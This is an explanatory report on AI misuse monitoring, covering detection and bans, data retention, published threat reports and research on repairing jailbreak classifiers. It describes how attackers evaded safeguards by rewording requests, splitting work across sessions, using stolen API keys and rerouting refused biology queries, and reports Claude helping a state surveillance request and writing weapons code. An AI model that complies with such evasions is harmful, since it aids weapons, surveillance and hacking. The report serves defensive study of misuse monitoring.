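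The calculation also treats 100 requests as 100 independent chances to catch someone. If one attacker in ten had a jailbreak that fooled every classifier, the experts would catch 89% of attackers instead of 99.4%, and more requests from the other attackers could never raise the figure above 90%. Redwood Research answers that users can't experiment for long without getting banned. But users can practise on open-weight models, and Redwood Research wants red teams to do the same. It would accept the system only if a red team had a very high chance of being caught within about 50 varied requests.

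*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the research group CeSIA, describes tests of specialised misuse detectors in early 2025. Some missed harmful questions in plain language, yet flagged harmless ones that looked like jailbreaks. General-purpose models did better than the specialised detectors when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. A vote among three of them raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, in a test of only 100 prompts. The models also answered many questions that they themselves classified as harmful, which supports using a separate check. These detection rates are far above the 5% that Redwood Research needs. But the researchers could not test leading developers' own monitoring systems, and an attacker would tailor requests to evade the system in place.

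How quickly experts review flags also matters. If an expert doesn't read the first flag until the next morning, an attacker who sends 100 requests in an afternoon will already have finished. Redwood Research suggests pausing accounts that have many requests waiting for review, which would also delay some honest customers.

If 200 attackers each had a 0.6% chance of escape, about one would succeed on average. Redwood Research would therefore shut down the biology model, or make the monitoring much stricter, if more than three FBI investigations were open at once. If 200 attackers each sent one request, the classifiers would flag about ten of them, so the limit would be reached early as long as the experts kept up.

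Bans work only if banned people can't come back, so the passport check matters more to the argument than any single classifier. The check is weakest against people with stolen identities or government backing. Redwood Research would also consider banning a suspect's close associates, at least temporarily, which would mean that a mistaken ban harms more people.

For hacking, the essay concedes that the main model will need the dangerous skills and that checking the identity of all its users may be impossible. It argues that looser control could be enough, because the main danger is cheaper labour for criminals who already know how to hack. It roughly estimates that keeping damage below $100 million might require keeping malicious requests below 100,000. That estimate would not apply to a model that could carry out a severe attack largely by itself. Monitoring could also miss misuse by customers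 who train their own version of a model, because they could add knowledge that the monitoring classifiers lack. The scheme does not address open-weight models.

Redwood Research's argument is strong for misuse that takes a long project on a service that checks identities. The argument is much weaker for harms that take only a few requests, and for services that anyone can join with a new email address.

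### Data retention and privacy

Redwood Research thinks users should expect that their requests to powerful models are not private, much like emails to a contractor. Many businesses expect privacy and want zero data retention, under which the developer keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers. Without those records, the developer can't compare a request with earlier ones.

AI companies already store ordinary users' conversations. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded from those logs.

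These retention periods affect what monitoring can find. In the invented example from the previous section, safeguards stretched a harmful project to 70 days, so a 30-day log would never contain all of it. A two-flag rule could still work, because the developer keeps flagged material for longer. But a system such as Magnet, which assembles a case from requests that look innocent, might no longer have access to the early ones.

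On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days. It argued that some attacks, including state-sponsored espionage, become visible only across many requests. Employees can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. In a risk report quoted in Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs*, the company predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

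Some customers objected to having their data retained. According to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, and Booz Allen barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. Palantir pressed for a permanent guarantee that its data would not be retained. Several security specialists interviewed for the article defended the logs, including Steven Swift of Suzu Labs, who said developers could hardly build adequate safeguards without them.

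OpenAI took a different approach in August, when it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. It also announced Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse across several interactions. Customers must provide storage that they control. Automated checks look for suspicious patterns and send OpenAI a short signal describing the type of activity, while the prompts and answers remain hidden from its staff. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* adds that customers can investigate an alert in their own records and share those records with OpenAI to appeal its decision.

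This protects privacy but makes the developer's decisions harder to check. OpenAI may have to restrict an account based on a signal without reading the conversation behind it. An honest customer can clear its name by handing over the records, but it gives up its privacy by doing so, and a guilty customer has no reason to hand them over.

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the data used to detect misuse can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. The customer's own staff do the human review, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. This could work well at a large bank, which has people who can investigate a rogue employee. It would not help if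 the customer itself were the attacker, so the choice of eligible customers is an important safeguard. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases and aims to make it broadly available this autumn. It has also told some organisations that they can use Fable with zero retention.

Strict retention rules can also drive customers away from monitored systems. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are looking at open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. If these companies switch, the developers of the open models can't monitor how the companies use them.

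## What has abuse monitoring caught, and what does its record leave out?

AI companies publish some of what their monitoring finds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion), surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (secretly using one company's model to train another's). Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. They help explain how investigations work and what happens after a ban, but they don't show how common misuse is.

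### From detection to ban

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, and study changes that help it spread and escape the immune system. Anthropic's reviewers looked further into this dual-use research because it was planned for a military institute.

They traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through computers in the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers wrote. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay network, and alerted other AI companies and government authorities.

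The classifier had blocked every request about the original grant, but the bans barely interrupted the operator, which was back within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further, and its customers were still reaching Claude through zero-retention partners. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for unnecessary refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

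A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all.

Anthropic found the group during an internal investigation into weapons development and banned its accounts. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. The group had also built simulation software that runs offline, so it could continue some of the work after the ban. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives, but gives no test results for them.

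The Kenya investigation began with a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned operator returning to OpenAI's service. Anthropic then found an account that used Claude to write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and make them look like ordinary citizens' spontaneous opinions. Anthropic removed the account and built a detector for this pattern of behaviour. As far as Anthropic could tell, the posts had not reached anyone outside a small network of fake accounts and local influencers.

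Outside tips led to two of the nine influence operations in the report. One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and exposed an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The tips suggest that Anthropic's own monitoring had missed both operations or had not yet recognised them.

### How far the operations had gone

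| Operation | Progress before Anthropic acted | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya platform | Serving dozens of researchers | Operator returned within days |
| Rocket software in Yemen | One test launch, apparently failed | Group still had its offline tools |
| Phone surveillance system in Mali | Built to cover about 25 million SIM cards | System stayed in use |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles, few real readers | No return reported |
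| Dating apps with AI personas | At least 25,000 people contacted in two weeks | No return reported |
| Distillation by Alibaba | Up to nearly 3 million exchanges a day | Alibaba switched to other accounts |

Influence operations are among the easier kinds of misuse to stop early, because their operators use Claude to plan campaigns and write posts before publishing anything. A social media company usually sees the posts only once they are circulating. But early detection may not prevent much harm, since most of the content Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine interest.

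Several groups of hackers had already done serious damage. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, copied email from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic does not explain how it found the group or report whether its members came back.

Another attacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The attacker got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Stolen keys weaken identity checks because the attacker's requests are mixed with those of an honest customer, and they weaken bans because cancelling a key only forces the attacker to find another.

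In Mali, a consultant apparently working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system that could produce a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped further design work with Claude, but could not switch off the system because it runs on local models.

The dating apps would have been hard to detect from their conversations alone. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed that the operator was deceiving people and charging them for it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told Apple and Google how the apps avoided detection during app store review.

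### Biological research with unclear intent

The chikungunya project is one of five biological cases in Anthropic's report. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Anthropic describes most as ordinary civilian science, though a CNN story run by Scripps News described the efforts as potentially concerning. Only some had notable dual-use potential, and Anthropic does not say how many.

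Even in the five published cases, Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withholds the names of their institutions and countries to protect them, which also prevents outsiders from checking its judgement. In the two cases about venoms and toxins, the bans were for using Claude from unsupported countries, so they are not evidence either way about whether the research was dangerous.

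The classifiers let most of the toxin work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these scientists were experts studying new molecules that might become either painkillers or poisons. In another case, a customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, about how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. The classifiers did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

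Classifiers made a difference in a bird flu case. A researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals, a kind of work that the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block. The researcher instead used the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, exchanging thousands of messages over several weeks. Anthropic thinks these models mostly helped with routine tasks and were much less useful than its stronger models would have been.

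Anthropic concludes that it should offer advanced biology capabilities only to verified users and keep enough data to detect misuse. The cases support that conclusion, especially the one in which a platform used zero retention to hide its customers' requests. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish after it had adopted a contested data-retention policy, so they are not an independent test of that policy.

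### What the 67% figure measures

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the 832 accounts it studied (67.3%) used AI to write malware. The company had banned all 832 for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The fuller analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), explains that these were only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because they had enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques.

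The figure covers only the banned accounts in the study, so it doesn't measure the share of all hackers, or even of all banned hackers, who use AI to write malware. If Anthropic had banned 3,000 accounts for hacking, and only 30% of the 2,168 outside the study had tried to write malware, the share among all banned accounts would be about 40%. Classifiers may also be better at recognising malware than other kinds of hacking, which would raise the share of malware writers among the accounts Anthropic catches.

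Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds points for how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Multiplying these factors would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. Adding them keeps such cases visible, but it means the score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

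The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that attackers made more use of AI inside networks they had already entered, for tasks such as finding user accounts and copying data. This suggests that attackers changed their behaviour, but the study can't separate that change from changes in what Anthropic could detect.

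The highest score, 100, went to GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the state-sponsored group behind a spying campaign that the company reported in November 2025. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools so that Claude could run them. Claude looked for weaknesses, broke into systems, stole passwords and decided what to do next. People stepped in at only a few important points. The group got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries before Anthropic stopped it.

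This group stood out because Claude could link many steps into one attack with little supervision. Counting techniques would not have revealed how dangerous the group was, since it used 30, while the median account in the study used 16 and some low-risk accounts used more than 30. Anthropic is developing ways to detect this linking of steps, and has added checks to its most capable models that block prohibited hacking requests as they arrive. By September 2026, however, Anthropic had seen similar methods among every type of attacker it investigated, including people working alone.

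### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had stopped and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. The count covers only the networks that OpenAI chose to report, so although it is tiny for a service as large as ChatGPT, it doesn't measure total misuse.

The cases from February 2026 include a fake dating service that targeted Indonesian men. According to The News International's *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, OpenAI estimated that the service was defrauding hundreds of people a month, so it was well established when OpenAI banned its accounts. OpenAI also banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had organised a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi.

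OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that campaigned against building data centres in the United States. In August, OpenAI reported banning accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its investigators started with AI-written social media posts and then discovered a website full of copied academic work. According to Constantinescu (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, 34 of the 36 articles they checked came from elsewhere. The campaign's overall audience was fairly small, though some of the Telegram channels involved had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers.

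OpenAI has also seen banned operators return. In October 2025, it described a returning influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of an attack. Banning such a group from ChatGPT removes only one of its tools, and the group could also continue with open-weight models.

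### What the published cases cannot show

Companies decide which cases to publish. To its credit, Anthropic includes some embarrassing ones. In one, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials, then answered a reworded request by naming ten private citizens for the authorities to control. But a company has reasons to choose cases that support its policies or harm its competitors. Anthropic's report accuses seven Chinese AI companies of illicit distillation, and outsiders cannot check most of the account records behind those accusations.

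The record leaves out misuse that went undetected. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic reports no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards could explain this, and some evidence suggests they helped. Employees of the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model, which they thought were less well protected. But Fable came out only in June, so attackers had less time to misuse it, and Anthropic may have missed some who did.

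A company could estimate how much abuse its monitoring misses by hiring a red team to carry out realistic harmful projects on ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring staff. It could then publish the share of projects the staff detected and how far each had gone before they detected it.

Outside investigators could provide another estimate. Suppose monitoring finds 60 operations in a year and outsiders independently find 20, of which 12 are among the 60. If the outsiders' cases are representative, monitoring catches 12 out of 20, or 60%, of all operations, so the total is about 100. The true total would probably be higher, because both groups are more likely to find careless operators.

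Reviewing a random sample of conversations that no classifier flagged would also help, but the sample would have to be very large. If reviewers found no misuse in 3 million randomly chosen conversations, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in a million. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to about 100 harmful ones among them. Reviewers would also miss harmful projects that attackers had split into innocent-looking requests.

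The number of bans is a poor measure of harm prevented. To judge what bans achieve, we would need to know how long users were active before being banned, how many harmful answers they had received by then, and how many returned within, say, 90 days. Companies would also need to publish how many bans they reversed on appeal.

### Incident-reporting laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, a developer has two days to file a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights,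 property or the environment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They also include cases where a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.

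Most of the public will not see these reports. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The EU code does not require developers to publish their incident reports either. Neither set of rules requires companies to disclose how many users they ban, how many banned users return, or how much misuse their monitoring misses in tests.

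## How is a newly found weakness repaired?

Banning an attacker leaves the weakness in place, so the next person to find it can use it too. After learning of a weakness from a report or from monitoring, the developer's staff usually reproduce it and choose a repair. They then test the repair on harmless requests, release it gradually, and check that it holds.

### Finding and reproducing a weakness

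Someone who discovers a jailbreak can report it, use it, publish it or sell it. Bug bounties pay people to report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets harmful biological information past the company's classifiers. The programme runs through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties. Participants receive a list of forbidden questions and free access to a copy of the newest model with its current classifiers. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Anthropic also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

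In July 2026, OpenAI turned its biology bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing programme that will also cover later models. It raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Researchers in an ongoing programme can find weaknesses that appear when a company updates a model or its classifiers after launch.

In Anthropic's 2025 public jailbreak challenge, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. The four teams shared $55,000. Anthropic has also run a bounty on unreleased classifiers so that it could look for weaknesses before customers depended on the classifiers. For Fable 5, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for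 jailbreaks and proposed a way to rate how serious each one is.

Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's participants need permission to publish a jailbreak, even after the company has repaired the weakness. This makes it harder for attackers to copy or adapt the jailbreak, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the repair. Other companies may have the same weakness and not hear about it.

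Some people who find a jailbreak won't report it, however much a company pays. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that a developer's red team keep working after release. The team would search the internet for new jailbreaks and have enough money to buy them on the dark web, as a novice attacker might.

When a report arrives, staff try to reproduce the jailbreak on the public version with all its safeguards on. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Staff need to run the prompt many times to learn how often it works, and test it with many different questions to learn whether it is universal.

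Reproducing a weakness can also show that it is worse than it first seemed. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to impersonate users on other websites they had logged in to.

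### Choosing a repair

The quickest repair is usually to add a filter rule, so that ordinary software blocks any text matching a pattern, such as a phrase from the reported jailbreak. Attackers may get round the rule by changing the phrase. Retraining a classifier takes longer, but the classifier can then block rewordings as well. Retraining the main model is slower still, but it can make the model more resistant to many attacks at once. OpenAI took this approach with Astra, which refused far more hacking jailbreaks than its predecessor even without classifiers.

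If none of these repairs is ready, the developer can restrict access to the model or to the affected ability. Clymer and colleagues treat this as the last resort when new attacks defeat the safeguards completely and nobody can find a defence. They also recommend that developers practise their response before release, because staff who have never restricted access to a product may be slow to do it in an emergency.

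Some weaknesses lie outside the models, so retraining would not repair them. From May to August 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI strengthened them. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed those by changing the product. It repaired other weaknesses by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers further.

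### Repairing a classifier from one example

A report of a jailbreak often contains only one example. A classifier trained on that example may learn to recognise its wording and miss the same trick when it is worded differently. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way round this problem in *Rapid Response*. They argued that, because no defence had yet withstood every attack, developers should also learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

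The researchers used six known jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with an input classifier in front of it. Once they had collected one or more successful examples of a strategy, another language model summarised how an example worked and wrote variants that asked for different harmful things. It wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, even when it had only one example to work from.

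They then compared five defences that used the examples and variants:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter rules | A language model writes text patterns to block | Strong on the same strategies, much weaker on altered ones |
| Retrained classifier | The input classifier trains on jailbreaks and harmless prompts | Strongest on both |
| Simple classifier | A small statistical model compares numerical summaries of prompts | Much weaker on altered strategies |
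| Examples for the classifier | The classifier sees the five most similar known jailbreaks with each prompt | Less effective than retraining, but held up better than filter rules when strategies changed |
| Added reminder | A short text after the user's prompt encourages the main model to be careful | Gained little from the variants |

Retraining the classifier on one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of new attacks using those strategies more than 240-fold. It cut the rate more than 15-fold for altered versions of the strategies, which the classifier had not seen. For instance, an attack that worked 24% of the time before retraining would then work less than 0.1% of the time if it used the same strategy, and less than 1.6% if it used an altered one.

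Much of this improvement came from the variants. Retraining without them left an average success rate of 12% across the original and altered strategies, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 variants per strategy. The researchers kept the training sets the same size by repeating the original example when they had no variants, so the lower rate came from the variety of the examples, not the amount of training. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

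A classifier could block every jailbreak by blocking every prompt, so Peng and colleagues adjusted the retrained classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate on their training data the same as before. When they tested it on harmless prompts from real conversations, refusals rose only slightly. That test was rather favourable, because the classifier had trained on harmless prompts from the same collection, and a company's own customers might ask different questions.

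Some variants also lost their harmful content. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions, but it was only a request for a device to warn a community in an emergency. A classifier that learns to block prompts like that one may start blocking legitimate questions, so developers need to check the labels before training.

The experiment shows that one good example can be enough to repair a classifier against related attacks. It does not test the repair against someone trying to defeat it, because the researchers chose the altered strategies in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how the method works might design jailbreaks to exploit it. The models are also old, and the experiment begins after somebody has noticed the jailbreak.

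### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Even a good detector gets worse if nobody updates it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for those that worked, and the researchers used the votes to estimate each jailbreak's popularity on a given day.

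A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A large service receives far too many new prompts to label by hand, so the researchers tried retraining the detector on prompts it had labelled itself.

Each week, the current detector labelled all the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers added the labelled prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, retrained the detector, and used the new version the following week. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the detector they never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the one they retrained weekly missed 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels did no better.

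Self-labelling works when attacks change gradually. Suppose people alter a few sentences of a popular jailbreak each month. A detector trained in April still labels the May version correctly. After training on the May version, it can recognise the June version, which the April detector might have missed.

The first detector has to be good, however, because its mistakes become training data. When the researchers started with one week of correctly labelled data instead of a month, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. A detector trained on that week and never updated missed 2%. Retraining on correct labels reduced the misses to 0.2%, so the extra misses came from errors in the detector's own labels.

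The dataset also makes self-labelling look easier than it might be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts combined just 76 jailbreaks with different harmful requests, so the detector received many of the same texts week after week. The study covers only attacks within a single message, and it assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who did know could try to corrupt the training data by flooding the service with jailbreaks that the detector labels harmless.

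### Noticing a new kind of attack

Self-labelling fails on an attack unlike anything in the training data, because the detector labels the attack harmless and retraining then reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on two types of computer-generated jailbreak that were missing from the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one type and 14% of the other.

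A second method, active monitoring, is designed for such cases and looks at what a prompt makes a model do instead of what the prompt looks like. It starts with prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the user's request, and the system combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm. If a small test model gives harmful answers of at least five kinds, the system flags the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

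Active monitoring caught 51% of one new type and 79% of the other. On the main dataset it was less accurate than the weekly detector, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. (The paper's introduction once calls 4.1% the true positive rate, but its results table lists it as the miss rate.) Counting attempts that failed to produce a harmful answer as well, it missed 18.5%.

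A 1% false positive rate would produce too many false alarms on a large service, so Piet and colleagues suggest having analysts review the possible new threats that active monitoring flags, rather than automatically retraining the detector on them. Analysts could add the jailbreaks they confirm to the detector's training data, and self-labelling could then track gradual changes.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes another approach, a classifier that detects prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. After these updates, its F1 score on familiar prompts was still about 85%. F1 falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones.

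But harmful requests do not always look unfamiliar. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past a commercial classifier. Two were kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard never identified them as unfamiliar, so it did not learn to block them.

### An automated repair process in use

Ming and colleagues describe how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has automated most of this repair process for a classifier it sells to businesses. Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. To find harmful subjects that nobody has reported, the system also looks for conversations whose meaning differs from the training data. When it finds at least 30 similar conversations, staff decide whether they represent a new harm, a harmless change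 in what people ask, or noise.

Staff have to confirm every new threat before the system acts on it. Ming and colleagues keep this step partly to make it harder for an attacker to feed the system false training data.

Once staff have confirmed a threat, three language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless half teaches the classifier what it should still allow. If a jailbreak depends on an unusual writing style, the harmless half includes innocent requests in that style. If the threat involves requests for help with a harmful activity, such as illegal gambling, it includes questions about how to avoid gambling problems. Another part of the system checks that the labels are correct, which should remove mistakes like the one involving the emergency warning device.

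Before the repairs, Sangfor's classifier caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests; afterwards it caught 99%. On a test of role-play prompts, it had already caught 97% of harmful requests but had wrongly flagged 67% of harmless ones. The repairs cut this false positive rate to 1.7% without reducing the share of attacks caught.

The system concentrates training on examples that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, but keeps some easy ones. When the researchers trained on the difficult examples alone, the gambling classifier caught only 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. With some easy examples included, it wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless requests.

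Each repair starts from the original base model and uses the training data kept from all earlier rounds. This helps the classifier retain what it learned and lets Sangfor discard a bad version without carrying its faults into the next. The system can propose a new version for release only if the version's F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on each earlier threat.

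Small losses could add up under this rule, because the system compares each version only with the one before it. The score on an earlier threat could fall by four points in each of five rounds and end up 20 points lower without any version failing the test. That did not happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report. The score on the first threat was 96.7 after its repair and 96.2 five rounds later. Scores on five of six general safety tests also rose between the original and final versions, and the sixth fell by 0.2 points.

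Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to add 15 new threats to its classifier, and the automated system handled 14 of them. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the language models that write the examples were weak in that language. Staff took over the repair. Before Sangfor automated the work, they could handle three or four threats a month.

This is strong evidence that a company can repair a small classifier many times without losing much of what it learned earlier. But several of the researchers work for Sangfor. The system also covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it could not learn to recognise an attack that unfolds over a long conversation.

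### Releasing and checking a repair

After testing a repair, a developer can apply it to a small share of traffic and watch for a jump in refusals or complaints before extending it to the rest. A mistake then affects fewer honest users. But attackers can still use the weakness wherever the repair hasn't been applied, so a developer may release a repair for a dangerous jailbreak faster than one for a minor fault.

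The total time varies widely:

| Repair | Reported time |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent flaws found by CAISI | Within one business day of the report |
| New threats to Sangfor's classifier | 16 to 24 hours, previously 40 to 90 |
| ChatGPT weakness found by Aurascape | Within two weeks of the report |
| Fable 5's boundary between allowed and blocked biology | Several weeks |

In August 2025, the security company Aurascape found that people could manipulate the temporary computer environment that ChatGPT used during a session. OpenAI confirmed the problem on the day Aurascape reported it but took up to two weeks to repair it. Sangfor's figure for repair time includes about two hours of staff work, five hours to write the training examples, three to check them and six to train the classifier. Some repairs need another eight hours of training. The figure leaves out any wait for release approval.

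None of these times includes the period before anyone noticed the weakness. If attackers use a jailbreak for three months before someone reports it, they have had three months of use even if the developer repairs it in a day. Whether a repair is fast enough also depends on how much harm attackers can do before it is in place. A jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon needs a much faster repair than one that produces rude jokes.

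A model can pass a test right after a repair even if the repair did nothing, because models do not respond the same way every time. A jailbreak that still works on one attempt in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. With 50 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails drops to about 0.5%.

Later updates can also reopen an old weakness. OpenAI therefore tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing, which software engineers call regression testing. This shows whether known attacks still fail, but attackers may have found new ones. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks on Astra. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained an automated attacker by trial and error to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser before outsiders exploit them.

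The best way to check a repair is to let skilled people attack the system again. AISI did this throughout its work on OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025. OpenAI made the task easier by showing AISI's testers the internal reasoning of its monitoring models and turning off account bans. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become much stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated methods and set off many monitoring flags. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they found one.

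## How fast must a repair arrive, and how is a bad update avoided?

To prevent harm, a developer has to notice a weakness, repair it and put the repair into effect before an attacker exploiting it finishes their project. But a hurried update can also do damage, so developers need a way to test changes quickly and undo bad ones.

### How far an attacker gets before the repair

The invented project from earlier needs 100 answers, and an attacker can use 5 a day. Safeguards that add half a day per answer extend the project to 70 days. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that removes this delay, a newcomer needs only 20 days. If the developer then takes 4 days to notice the jailbreak, 1 to repair the classifier and 1 to release the new version, the repair stops the newcomer after 6 days, with 30 of the 100 answers.

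However, the newcomer keeps those 30 answers. Collecting them with the safeguards working would have taken 21 days, so the jailbreak saved 15 days. If the newcomer carries on, the whole project takes 55 days instead of 70, and the chance of lasting to the end rises from 10% to 16%.

An attacker who already has most of the answers gains even more. Someone with 80 needs four days to get the other 20, so they finish two days before the repair.

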